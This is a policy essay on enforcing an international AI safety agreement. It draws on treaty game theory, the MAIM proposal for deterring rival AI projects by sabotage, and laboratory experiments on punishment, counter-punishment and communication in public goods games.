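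The last of these is unusual, and an example with invented numbers shows how it can arise. In it, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0, and a disaster −3 to every state. Only the system that finishes first can cause a disaster, with a 15 per cent chance if its state raced and none if it paused. The leader wins 95 per cent of the time if both pause or both race, but 70 per cent if it pauses and the laggard races. The laggard races because it expects 0.30 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 3), or 0.12, against a paused leader, and only 0.05 if both pause. The leader stays paused because it expects about 0.57 from doing so and 0.36 from joining the race.

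A penalty slightly above 0.07, which is very small compared with the prize, would stop the laggard. But the leader can't supply it by threatening to restart its own programme, because the laggard knows that restarting would leave the leader worse off.

Roussel and colleagues find that states race most readily when they are almost level, because cutting corners is then most likely to decide the result. An essay in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the competition is, since both powers would get the technology at about the same time and keep the existing balance. Both can be right, because near parity a truce is worth more to both sides and is also more tempting to break. A believable penalty would therefore be most useful near parity.

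Their model also makes a pause more feasible when states doubt that anyone can build superintelligence, but progress in AI is reducing that doubt. Roussel and colleagues expect growing fear of losing control to counteract this. They cite polls and statements by scientists, including a survey in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed building superintelligence before it is demonstrably safe. But the model depends on what the leaders in Washington and Beijing believe, and an American poll is only weak evidence of that.

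### Threats that nobody would carry out

The economist Scott Barrett put the problem of empty threats at the centre of his theory of treaties. Because no world government can make a country sign an agreement or stay in it, he asked in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) which treaties would survive if every country acted only in its own interest. In such a treaty, no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. If a member leaves, its only punishment is that the others adjust their own efforts to suit their new situation.

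A simple case shows how little this can support. Suppose each unit of restraint is worth 1 point to every country in the world, and *x* units of restraint cost the country that undertakes them *x*²/2 points. A country on its own does 1 unit. Members of a treaty with *k* members take one another's benefits into account and do *k* units each. When one leaves, the rest cut back to *k* − 1. What a member gets by staying, minus what it would get by leaving, is

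$$\frac{(k-1)(3-k)}{2}$$

which turns negative as soon as there are more than three members. In a world of ten countries:

| Treaty members | Units of restraint per member | Payoff to a member | Payoff if that member left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

A treaty among all ten countries would benefit all of them but would collapse at once. The only lasting treaty has three members and yields 16 units of restraint worldwide, compared with 100 if all ten cooperated. Barrett found that large treaties could hold only when cooperation added little to what countries would have done anyway. His later work, including experiments with Astrid Dannenberg, examined the choice this leaves negotiators between a broad, shallow agreement and a narrow, deep one.

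Having fewer countries helps here too, as it did in the public goods game. If the United States and China were the only two countries in the example, each would earn 2 points inside the treaty and 1.5 if it left, so neither would leave. But the model assumes that a country leaves openly. If one country ran a secret project instead, the other would not know to respond. The model also assumes that the abandoned partner would rather reduce its own restraint than continue it alone. That is reasonable for emissions, but a government that feared its own AI systems might prefer to continue alone, like the leader in the previous example.

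Repeating the game helps less than it seems to, because states that threaten punishment can later decide against it. In the four-state public goods game, the other states would each earn 20 points by refusing to contribute and 32 by forgiving the cheat, so a state that foresees this has little reason to fear punishment. Barrett therefore also required that the injured states not prefer to waive the punishment.

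With two states, one penalty that works is for the cheat to contribute for one round while the injured state keeps its 20 points. The injured state then earns 36, more than the 32 it would get by forgiving, so it will insist on the penalty. The cheat earns only 16, but it will accept this if it values the next round at least a quarter as much as the current one. With three or more states and the same multiplier of 1.6, the injured states would earn less than 32 from this penalty and would be tempted to forgive the cheat.

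In AI, such a penance would require the state caught cheating to stop work while its rival gets ahead for a time. A government worried enough about its rival to cheat is very unlikely to agree to that. The strongest theoretical reason to doubt that a treaty alone can keep two great powers cooperating is that, if a punishment is severe enough to deter cheating, either the punisher would not carry it out or the offender would not submit to it.

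### Deterrence by sabotage

If a great power won't accept punishment, its rivals might sabotage the AI it is building. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang expect this to happen. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.

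The argument is that states would act to protect their own survival. A state that alone had superintelligence could perhaps disarm its rivals, and no rival could rely on a promise that it wouldn't. Each power would therefore rather sabotage the other's project than let it succeed. It could start with covert interference in training and escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. On this argument, the most important thing to prevent is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and design their own successors.

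On its own, this standoff would probably cause panic, so the proposal includes steps to calm it. Each side would explain in advance how it would escalate. It would also build its data centres far from cities, leave them unfortified, and eventually open them to inspection. Sabotage of this kind resembles the Protective Actions in the MIRI draft treaty, but it is not strictly a sanction because it would happen without a treaty.

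### Objections to sabotage, and the replies

David Abecassis, who later helped write that draft, tested the idea in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) against conditions from the study of deterrence. A rival must be unable to reach the forbidden result without crossing a clear line that others can monitor. The deterring state must be able and willing to carry out its threat. The threatened loss must be greater than what the target hopes to gain, and the target must care about losses.

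He thinks MAIM does badly on nearly all of these. AI improves gradually and in many skills at once, so a developer can approach automated research without taking any single step that looks like crossing a line. A recursion might also move too fast for a foreign government to notice and respond. Hendrycks and his co-authors hoped that the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to allow inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* likewise argues that seeing into a rival's laboratories is harder than the proposal assumes.

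Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most forecasts put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would be long enough to act. They also deny that a deterrent needs an exact line. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without defining one, and nobody has tested that threat. This is a fair point about cyberattacks but less reassuring for AI, because a research programme gradually automating itself, unlike a blackout caused by a cyberattack, is not obvious to everybody when it happens.

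The argument about cost is harder to answer. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, observed that a state loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged. It may as well try. Suppose superintelligence is worth 1,000 points to a government and the attempt uses resources worth 50. Even if saboteurs succeed nine times in ten, the government expects to gain 100 points, twice what it puts in. Saboteurs would have to succeed more than 95 per cent of the time for the government to expect a loss.

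Abecassis doubts that sabotage is nearly so reliable. A developer can restore a spoiled training run from an earlier copy, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably damaged only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In exercises where players acted out an AI crisis, he has seen the American and Chinese sides sabotage each other without ever halting progress. Root (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In his single-round game between the two countries, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each country ends up sabotaging the other. In these cases, sabotage is a continuing burden on those in the race but does not deter anyone from taking part.

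Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can be useful without stopping every project. A determined rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and it might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored every warning, the others would at least know what kind of rival they faced. This claim is much weaker than the name "mutual assured" implies, and it leaves open what happens if the rival races anyway.

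Threatening to attack data centres also risks war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI may make data centres much harder to hack, leaving missile strikes as the only effective threat. A government might also strike a building because it mistakenly believed a secret training run was under way there. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but blame the AI race for it, and argue that mistakes are less likely with agreed warnings than with improvised attacks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether deterrence or an open race is riskier, and their uncertainty seems justified.

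Wildeford and Oscar Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the victim may not know who attacked it, and that nobody can be sure of retaliating. Hendrycks and Khoja say this is the wrong standard for MAIM, which works by preventing a project, not by avenging an attack. They are right that a wrecked training run stays wrecked whoever did it. But covert sabotage is meant to be the mild first warning, and a developer that mistakes the damage for an ordinary fault does not learn where the line is.

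Both sides agree that the arrangement is temporary. Better algorithms and chips will let developers do more with smaller, more scattered machines, which are harder to find and attack. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that the arrangement will give states some years to build a verification system. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres, which outsiders can see, and would give up some of AI's benefits to do so.

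Reassurance is a different answer to the fear of attack. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggest that the United States could make itself safer by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, also prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. These ideas are close to Martin and Kelly's and face the same difficulty. A rival has to believe the assurance, and the technology could leave a country with little to lose by breaking it.

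### Few proposals to test

In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum looked for ways to enforce an AI agreement and found very few concrete proposals. They expect that enforcement would have to be very strong, and perhaps respond to quite small violations, and they suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point. The MIRI draft and the trade threat proposed by Goldstein and Salib have since filled only part of the gap. Most of the argument about punishing AI violations is still about punishment in general, and it depends on seven disputed points.

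| Disputed point | The case for sanctions | The case against relying on them |
|---|---|---|
| Does punishment pay for itself? | A threat that states believe costs nothing, because nobody has to carry it out | Threats sometimes fail, and then the punishers lose too |
| Does it survive retaliation? | Members can promise in advance not to hit back | A great power will hit back, perhaps with force |
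| Can states delegate it? | A common body can share the burden and judge fairly | Powerful states will not let a body rule against them |
| Does it work between unequals? | Control of chips or a large market gives leverage | The strongest can ignore a penalty, and a laggard may gamble anyway |
| Does it survive disagreement about the rules? | Measurable limits leave less to argue over | Many breaches are honest disputes, which penalties make worse |
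| Has it worked in treaties? | High compliance without penalties may only show that states promised little | States keep most treaties without penalties and rarely use the ones they have |
| Can it come in time? | An early line leaves months or years to act | A state may finish before others notice, and sabotage may only delay it |

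## Does punishment leave the group better off?

In theory, the option to punish should change nothing among players who care only about money. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested that prediction on 112 students with almost the same game as the four-state example. Each member of a group of four received 20 tokens per round, and every token put into the fund paid 0.4 tokens to each member. Each student played ten rounds in which they could punish the others and ten in which they could not. Some kept the same three partners throughout, while others got new partners every round and so had almost no chance of benefiting later from punishing someone.

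| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same partners, all ten rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same partners, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New partners each round, all ten rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New partners each round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

The prediction was badly wrong. Contributions sank towards zero without punishment, but when players could punish, eight of the ten groups that stayed together reached almost full cooperation. In an extra test in which no two people met twice, players still punished in the final round, when it could not earn them anything. Players mostly punished low contributors, and took more from someone the further they fell below the others' average. In groups that stayed together, low contributors who were punished gave more in the next round 89 per cent of the time.

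Fehr and Gächter think players punish out of anger. They asked people to imagine meeting a player who had given 2 tokens while everyone else gave about 16, and people typically rated their annoyance 6 out of 7. Anger may not drive governments in the same way. Trade officials who have to give up export revenue over a distant data centre will probably be less angry than a student who has just lost money to a cheat, though leaders and voters can get angry too.

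In these games, each punishment point took a tenth of the target's earnings for the round, and additional points cost the punisher progressively more. Fehr and Gächter simplified this in an experiment published in 2002, again with groups of four and 20 units per player. According to a Macmillan textbook caption, *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, each unit spent on punishment now took three from the target. Cooperation rose from round to round when players could punish and fell when they could not. Many later experiments have used the same one-to-three ratio.

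### What punishment has to earn back

Higher contributions don't by themselves make a group richer. Its welfare is what the members earn in total after subtracting what they lose by punishing and being punished. For a game with a fixed punishment ratio, the average player's earnings in a round are

$$\bar{\pi} = e + (m-1)\,\bar{c} - (1+k)\,\bar{s}$$

where *e* is the endowment, *m* the multiplier on the fund, *c̄* the average contribution, *s̄* the average amount a player spends on punishment, and *k* what each point of that spending takes from its target. With a multiplier of 1.6 and a ratio of one to three, each point of punishment destroys four points in all. Contributions must rise by 6.7 points to make up for it.

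It is hardest for punishment to leave a group better off when its members already cooperate fairly well. If they contribute 15 of their 20 points without any punishment, perfect cooperation would bring each of them only 3 more points a round. Spending just 0.75 points each on punishing would cancel that gain.

In the first round of Fehr and Gächter's experiments, groups that could punish earned about 40 per cent less than groups that could not. Groups with fixed partners were earning more with punishment than without it by the fourth round, but groups of strangers took until the ninth. In the last round, fixed groups that could punish earned roughly 20 per cent more than those that could not. Their contributions alone would have put them about 40 per cent ahead, so punishment was still cancelling around half the gain.

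### Winners who didn't punish

Other experimenters found that punishment brought the group no gain. For *Winners Don't Punish* (2008), Dreber, Rand and colleagues had 104 students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with a three-in-four chance of another round after each one. A player could cooperate, paying 1 unit so that the other received 2 (or 3, in another version), or defect, taking 1 unit from the other. In some sessions players could also punish, paying 1 unit to take 4 from the other.

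In two versions of a game run by Dreber and colleagues, the option to punish raised the share of cooperative choices from 21 to 52 per cent and from 43 to 60 per cent. Average earnings didn't change significantly in either. The people who earned most punished least, and in one version the five top earners never punished. Bad luck could produce the same pattern, because players whose partners defect more often earn less and have more occasions to punish. Dreber and colleagues therefore looked at what players did immediately after a partner defected. High earners tended to defect in return, while low earners tended to punish.

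*When Punishment Pays* (2013) raises a good objection to generalising from this experiment. With two players, refusing to cooperate already hurts the cheat and nobody else, so a separate punishment adds little. This limits what the experiment shows about larger groups, but makes it more relevant to a deal between the United States and China. Either country could respond to cheating by withdrawing its own cooperation, as the high earners did, and resuming its programme. It would then avoid the burden of imposing a separate penalty, though that burden may be worth bearing to prevent a new race.

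### Time, and the accuracy of the record

Dreber's pairs played at most nine rounds together, and Fehr and Gächter's groups played ten. Gächter suspected that this was too short to show the benefits of punishment, so he, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton ran the public goods game for either 10 or 50 rounds. The 207 participants played in groups of three, with the ratio of one to three. *Why punishment is worth it in the end* (Yong, 2008) reports that over 10 rounds, the option to punish raised contributions by 3.6 tokens but lowered earnings by 4.7 tokens a round. Over 50 rounds, it raised contributions by 9.6 tokens and earnings by about 3.

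Spending on punishment helps explain the difference. Every token in the fund paid half a token to each of the three players, so the multiplier in the formula was 1.5. The figures then imply that players spent about 1.6 tokens a round on punishment in the short game and less than half a token in the long game. Players who knew they had 50 rounds to play also gave more and punished less from the start. Gächter's explanation, in Live Science's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, is that free riders learn that some players will punish them, and after that the threat is mostly enough to deter them.

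Earnings collapsed in the fiftieth and final round, when players cheated or punished because there were no later rounds to worry about. An AI safety agreement may face the same problem. A state that expects to gain a decisive lead within a year has little reason to fear later sanctions, however long the treaty is supposed to run.

The long-run gain also depends on players knowing who cheated. *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2011) repeated the 50-round game with 339 students in Australia. Players now had to contribute all 20 tokens or none. In half of the sessions, the computer wrongly showed everyone one contribution in ten as a refusal to contribute.

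| Average earnings per round | No punishment | One point takes 3 | One point takes 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate record | 22.80 | 23.66 | 25.45 |
| One contribution in ten shown as cheating | 22.02 | 19.10 | 23.48 |

Harsher punishment left players richer when the record was accurate. When the record was faulty, ordinary punishment seems to have left them poorer than no punishment. The groups differed so much that a simple comparison can't rule out chance, but nothing suggests that ordinary punishment helped in that case. With harsh punishment, players earned only about as much as they would have without any.

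Each contributor had a 10 per cent chance of being wrongly recorded as a cheat, so if all three members of a group contributed, the chance that at least one looked like a cheat was 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent, in every round. Players spent more than twice as much on ordinary punishment as they did with an accurate record. Contributors who lost points because of such an error were less likely to contribute the next time. The computer never recorded a real cheat as a contributor, but inspectors of AI projects would also miss some real cheats, which would weaken the deterrent further.

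### Fourteen features at once

By 2020, there were many experiments on punishment, and their results disagreed. The experiments differed in group size, length, the price of punishment and much else, so comparing them couldn't show which differences mattered. Counting how many found a benefit doesn't help much either. The 2019 review *Punishment* points to signs that journals favour studies in which punishment worked, and most of the encouraging studies gave targets no way to retaliate.

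Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features of a public goods game together. Groups had 2 to 20 members and played 1 to 30 rounds, and some could chat. The experiment also varied the return on contributions, the cost and impact of punishment, the option to reward other players, and what players knew about one another's earnings. In total, 7,100 people made 147,618 decisions under 360 sets of conditions. *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games* (2026), the team's article in Science, has the same design and main results.

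The study had two waves. The first covered a great many settings, mostly once each, to look for patterns. The second ran 20 new, randomly chosen settings 8 to 12 times each with punishment and the same number of times without, to see whether the patterns held.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions, first wave | 73% of endowment | 80% |
| Contributions, second wave | 74% | 82% |
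| Normalized efficiency, first wave | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Normalized efficiency, second wave | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Normalized efficiency is a measure of welfare that allows a fair comparison between games with different multipliers:

$$\text{normalized efficiency} = \frac{E_{\text{group}} - E_{\text{none}}}{E_{\text{full}} - E_{\text{none}}}$$

*E*<sub>group</sub> is what the group earned after all punishments and rewards. *E*<sub>none</sub> is what it would have earned if nobody had contributed, and *E*<sub>full</sub> is what it would have earned if everybody had contributed everything, both without punishments or rewards. A score of 0 therefore means that the group earned no more than a group of free riders, and a score of 1 means that it earned as much as a group of perfect cooperators.

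In the four-state example, the group earns 80 points if nobody contributes and 128 if everyone does. When one state cheats and nobody punishes it, the group earns 116 points, a score of 0.75. When the other three punish the cheater, the total falls to 92 and the score to 0.25. The score can drop below 0 if players contribute nothing and still punish one another.

The average group in the study gave more with punishment but ended up with less. The drop was smaller in the second wave and narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.056). Groups probably ended up with less partly because those without punishment were already giving nearly three quarters of what they had, which left little room for punishment to raise contributions.

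The effect of punishment varied widely around the average. In the first wave, punishment raised normalized efficiency from 0.56 to 0.80 (a 43 per cent gain) in the most favourable cluster of settings and lowered it from 0.78 to 0.44 (a 44 per cent loss) in the least favourable. In the second wave, which had more groups per setting, the largest gain was 29 per cent and the largest loss was again 44 per cent.

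These extremes are probably somewhat exaggerated, because with 20 settings and a limited number of groups in each, the highest and lowest results are partly due to chance. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that only about a third of the variation between settings reflects real differences in how well punishment works (34 per cent in the first wave and 37 in the second). Even so, punishment clearly helps in some settings and hurts in others.

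### What made the difference

To find out which features mattered, Alsobay and colleagues used the first wave to fit a statistical model that predicted a game's result with punishment from its features and its result without punishment. They then scrambled one feature at a time across the new games of the second wave. The more this worsened the predictions, the more the feature mattered.

| Feature | Rise in prediction error | Effect on groups that can punish |
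|---|---|---|
| Players can talk | 60% | Helps |
| Money starts in the common fund | 18% | Helps if players can withdraw part of it, hurts if they must choose all or nothing |
| Number of rounds | 11.5% | More rounds help only if players can talk |
| Players can reward one another | 4.6% | Helps |
| Force of punishment relative to its cost | About 0 | Hardly any |

Communication mattered more than three times as much as any other factor. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that players used the chat to agree on how much each should give and when to punish, which kept them from punishing arbitrarily or piling several penalties on one offender. Their experiment can't show that this is the mechanism. One group of 15 used the chat to coordinate on rewards instead. They noticed that rewards paid out more than they cost, spent all their coins on rewarding one another in every round, and scored 27 on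 a scale where perfect cooperation earns 1. The researchers left that game out of the analysis.

The model was also given the group's result without punishment, so the 60 per cent doesn't simply reflect talkative groups cooperating better anyway. But each setting in the first wave had only one game without punishment, which gives a rough estimate of how such groups usually do. Some of the weight on talking may therefore reflect benefits that talking brings with or without punishment.

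The finding about length seems to conflict with Gächter's 50-round game, in which players gained from punishment without being able to talk. The two results may be compatible, because Alsobay's games stopped at 30 rounds and had up to 20 players, and a group of three playing 50 rounds can learn much more easily who will punish.

The finding about the force of punishment conflicts with Ambrus and Greiner, whose players did best when each point spent on punishment took six from its target. Alsobay and colleagues tested nothing above four, and they warn that their model may have fit chance patterns in the first wave of data on this point. Their result doesn't show that a token fine would be enough for an AI safety agreement, because a state weighing a penalty against the benefits of leading in AI has far more at stake than a player with 20 coins. It better supports the narrower claim that making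 a penalty somewhat harsher or cheaper to impose will not rescue an arrangement that is badly designed in other ways.

Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 academics and 500 members of the public to forecast the results of the 20 new settings. The model accounted for 53 per cent of the variation in the results, while the academics' average forecast accounted for 2 per cent and the public's for 5. None of the 553 forecasters beat the model. The comparison is a little unfair, since the model had learned from hundreds of games on the same platform, and only six of the academics were recruited for having written papers on public goods games. It still suggests that a negotiator's hunch about whether a penalty clause will do more good than harm deserves little trust.

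### Outside the laboratory

In *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?* (2012), the philosopher Francesco Guala accepted that people make sacrifices to punish cheats in experiments but argued that they seldom do so in ordinary life. He looked at anthropologists' accounts of small societies without police or courts, where peer punishment ought to be most visible. People there mostly dealt with offenders through gossip, mockery and avoidance, which required little sacrifice. Communities usually acted together when they imposed harsher punishments, so no single person bore the burden or the danger.

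A threat that works never has to be carried out, so a better test is to break a rule and see how people respond. Loukas Balafoutas and Nikos Nikiforakis did this in the main underground station in Athens, where their helpers dropped litter or blocked the side of the escalator that people use for walking. A minority of passers-by told the helpers off, even though they would almost certainly never see them again. Fewer people objected when the helpers broke the better-known rule.

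In later experiments that the two ran with Bettina Rockenbach at German railway stations, people who had seen someone drop litter were less willing to help that person pick up fallen belongings. When they had the option of withholding help, fewer of them confronted the offender. Withholding help is an everyday form of exclusion, and people seem to have found it more comfortable than confrontation.

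In Fehr and Gächter's laboratory, people punished worse offenders more heavily. But in the stations, dropping more litter did not lead to more punishment, either by confrontation or by refusing help, and people worried more about how a serious offender might react. If governments behave similarly, peer punishment will be weakest against the violations that matter most. For example, a small state may well protest about a late report but stay silent about a superpower's secret training run.

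States have treaties and stay in contact through embassies, unlike strangers at a station, who have no agreement and no reason to expect to meet again. The small societies Guala describes are a closer comparison, and people there discussed the heavier punishments before carrying them out collectively.

### An agreement whose members talk

The United States and China communicate through their AI dialogue and the incident channel they agreed on in September 2026. Going by the experiments, communication is the feature most likely to make a penalty worthwhile. But the players could chat throughout the game to settle who owed what, which the two governments have yet to do in public. The nearest equivalent would be regular meetings at which the governments agreed, before any violation, what would count as one and what the response would be.

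Groups can learn to coordinate punishment, which directly addresses the second-order free-rider problem. In Baum and Richerson (2025), *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, groups of ten students played a game in which punishment worked better the more players joined in. Players could write messages to one another, and each group either passed written advice to the next or had some of its members stay on. Over successive groups, players came to coordinate their punishment.

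Talking may even make penalties unnecessary. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2017), in *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations*, found that a simple appeal to players' goodwill could produce high cooperation over many rounds without punishment. This gives some support to the Chayeses' view that states respond to persuasion. The evidence on criticism is less encouraging. In *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (2024), groups that could fine one another earned less at first than groups that could only express disapproval publicly. Over the rounds, however, earnings rose in the groups that could fine and fell in the groups that could only disapprove.

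All of this evidence comes from people playing for small sums. Alsobay's participants in the second wave and most of the first came from the recruitment site Prolific, lived in the United States, Britain or Canada, and spoke fluent English. Their 20 coins for a round were worth about 7 cents. Punishment works differently in other societies, and nobody has run the 14-feature study outside this population. Abdullah Almaatouq, who led the project with Alsobay, warned in MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026) of a "large gap" between such games and real settings like vaccination or recycling. The gap between these games and a treaty among nuclear powers is far larger. A government with a secret AI programme would have much more reason to lie than a player in the chat with 7 cents at stake.

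Before deciding whom to punish, everyone in Alsobay's games also saw exactly how much each of the others had put into the fund, so anyone who lied in the chat was found out within one round. No AI safety agreement can yet offer that certainty. Ambrus and Greiner's players lacked it for one contribution in ten, which was enough to wipe out the gains from punishing. The United States and China would therefore have to agree on inspections before a penalty was likely to leave either of them better off.

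## What happens when the punished strike back

In the four-state example, the free rider accepted its punishment and ended with 26 points, while its three punishers had 22 each. Suppose that it instead retaliates, spending 3 points to take 9 from one of its punishers. That punisher ends the round with 13 points, when it would have had 24 if it had not punished the free rider. The free rider has 23, and the four states together have 80, the same total as if nobody had contributed.

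### Why the sanction may never happen

A self-interested state had reason to spend 2 points on punishing, because bringing the cheat back into line earned it 8 more in the next round. A state that also expects to lose 9 points gives up 11 to earn 8, so it stays out. If *r* is the chance that the free rider will hit it, joining the sanction pays only when

$$8 > 2 + 9r$$

which means that *r* has to be below two thirds.

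The free rider needs to threaten only one state in advance. That state drops out, and the two remaining punishers are too few to deter the free rider. They can see this, so they have little reason to spend their points, and the free rider keeps its 44 points. It never has to retaliate, so an outsider would see only a violation that went unpunished.

A free rider who strikes back gives up 3 points and recovers nothing in that round, but saves 18 if this deters the others from punishing the next violation. Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, points out a further advantage. Punishers can leave punishment to one another, whereas a player who strikes back protects only itself and can't leave the task to anyone else.

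### A right of reply in the laboratory

Nikiforakis changed Fehr and Gächter's game so that punished players could retaliate. At Royal Holloway, University of London, 60 students in groups of four played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. After each round of punishment, players learned who had punished them and could take points from those people only. Another 24 students played without the chance to retaliate, as a control.

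| Average contribution, out of 20, in groups with fixed partners | No punishment | Punishment with a right of reply | Punishment without one (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten rounds | 3.5 | 8.4 | 14.8 |
| Last round | 0.1 | about 3 | 12.5 |

The control had only three fixed groups, and they were more generous even without punishment, so letting punished players strike back probably did somewhat less damage than the table suggests. But cooperation clearly broke down over the ten rounds. In one group, three players gave all 20 tokens in most rounds while the fourth never gave more than 13. The three hardly punished this player, and from the seventh round they cut their own contributions sharply.

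Players retaliated against 30 per cent of punishments in fixed groups and 25 per cent among strangers. In the fixed groups, about 85 per cent of these retaliations were at least as heavy as the original punishment. Most punishments therefore drew no retaliation, but the risk was enough to deter many people from punishing. In the four-state example, a one-in-four chance of losing 9 points raises a punisher's expected loss from 2 points to 4.25.

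Punishment also did less to raise contributions. Only 30 per cent of punished players in the fixed groups gave more afterwards, compared with 89 per cent in Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups. Groups of strangers earned less with punishment than without it in nine of the ten rounds, and fixed groups did in six. The published version, Nikiforakis (2008), likewise reports that players avenged about a quarter of punishments and that groups earned less than groups without punishment.

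### Revenge against the duty to punish

A second chance to punish could also help, because players could use it against second-order free riders, who had left the punishing to others. *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment* (Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair, 2007) separated this effect from retaliation by varying what players knew. In the experiment, 120 students in Rennes played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four.

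| What players knew when they could punish again | What they could do with it | Average contribution, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No second chance to punish | Nothing | 15.5 |
| Who had punished the others, but not themselves | Punish those who hadn't punished | 16.2 |
| Who had punished them, but not the others | Take revenge | 7.2 |
| Who had punished everyone | Both | 10.6 |
| The same, with five chances to punish in each round | Both, repeatedly | 9.9 |

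The possibility of revenge cut contributions by more than half in one comparison and by about a third in the other. Pressure on people who hadn't punished raised contributions a little, but with only six groups in each version, the gains could have been due to chance. An AI safety agreement that required its members to join in sanctions would have the same weakness if they feared the offender more than one another.

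When players could use a second chance to punish only for revenge, they earned 19.9 tokens a round, slightly less than the 20 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. With five chances to punish, they earned even less, and average earnings were negative in the early rounds. Punishments took about 41 per cent of what each player had earned from the fund and their own savings, not counting what the punishers spent. In one exchange, a player who had contributed 12 tokens assigned 5 punishment points to a player who had contributed none. The free rider assigned 1 point in return, the contributor assigned 3 more, and then each assigned the other 2.

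### Feuds, and the price of avoiding them

In *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds*, Nikiforakis and Engelmann (2011) let players determine how long a round of punishment lasted, and found that players used strategies that prevented feuds. When a feud could carry over from one round to the next, players punished much less, and cooperation and earnings fell increasingly behind those in a game without retaliation. The absence of feuds was therefore a poor sign that the arrangement worked, just as the absence of accusations between governments would be for an AI safety agreement.

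*In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) tested a longer version in which fixed groups played 30 rounds, giving punishment more time to raise earnings. Contributions held up fairly well even when players could retaliate, but some players kept feuding, so spending on punishment never declined. In the last 15 rounds, players earned 27.7 tokens a round when nobody could retaliate, 24.3 when they could, and 22.7 with no punishment. The gap between the last two figures is too small to rule out chance. The long-run benefit that Gächter, Renner and Sefton found over 50 rounds seems to depend on protecting punishers from retaliation.

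Players feuded freely in another study, *I Dare You to Punish Me* (Fehl, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2012), which gave 96 students €20 each and put them in groups of four. Players chose whether to pay €1 into a fund, then had five rounds in which they could punish one another, knowing who had punished whom. They did this three times with new partners, and 85.4 per cent of them punished somebody at least once in the 15 punishment rounds.

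Fehl and colleagues counted a vendetta whenever one player punished another, the target retaliated, and the first player punished again. They found 71, about one for each group in each of the three games. The average vendetta lasted nearly four of the five rounds, and almost half ended only because the rounds ran out. Students who got into one finished with an average of €10.44, while those who never did kept €17.05. The share of contributors still rose from 48 to 72 per cent. But the average student left with €13.41 and would have kept the full €20 if nobody had contributed or punished.

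Whether a punishment led to a vendetta depended on how the two players had behaved beforehand. When a contributor punished a free rider, a vendetta followed in only 23 per cent of cases. When a free rider punished a contributor, or a player punished someone who had behaved the same way, one followed about half the time. If governments react in a similar way, verification would both detect cheating and, by providing clear evidence of a violation, make the offender less likely to retaliate against a penalty.

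Fehl and colleagues also had 42 students play in pairs, which is a closer model for the United States and China. Only 12 vendettas occurred, and three of the seven sessions had none. This is mildly encouraging, but about four fifths of the players in pairs cooperated from the start, so they had less to quarrel about. They also finished with an average of only €15.40 out of their €20.

### Tariffs and rare earths

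The United States and China had a real exchange of this kind in 2025. On 2 April President Trump announced a tariff of 34 per cent on Chinese goods, on top of the 20 per cent he had added earlier that year. Two days later China matched the 34 per cent and began to require export licences for seven rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets in cars and weapons. By 11 April the new American tariffs had reached 145 per cent and the Chinese ones 125 per cent, high enough to stop much of the trade between the two countries.

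In Geneva on 12 May the two governments cut the rates to 30 and 10 per cent for 90 days, and later extended the truce. In October China widened its rare earth controls and Trump threatened a further tariff of 100 per cent. The two leaders met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed to de-escalate again. China suspended the October controls for a year but kept the licensing system it had introduced in April.

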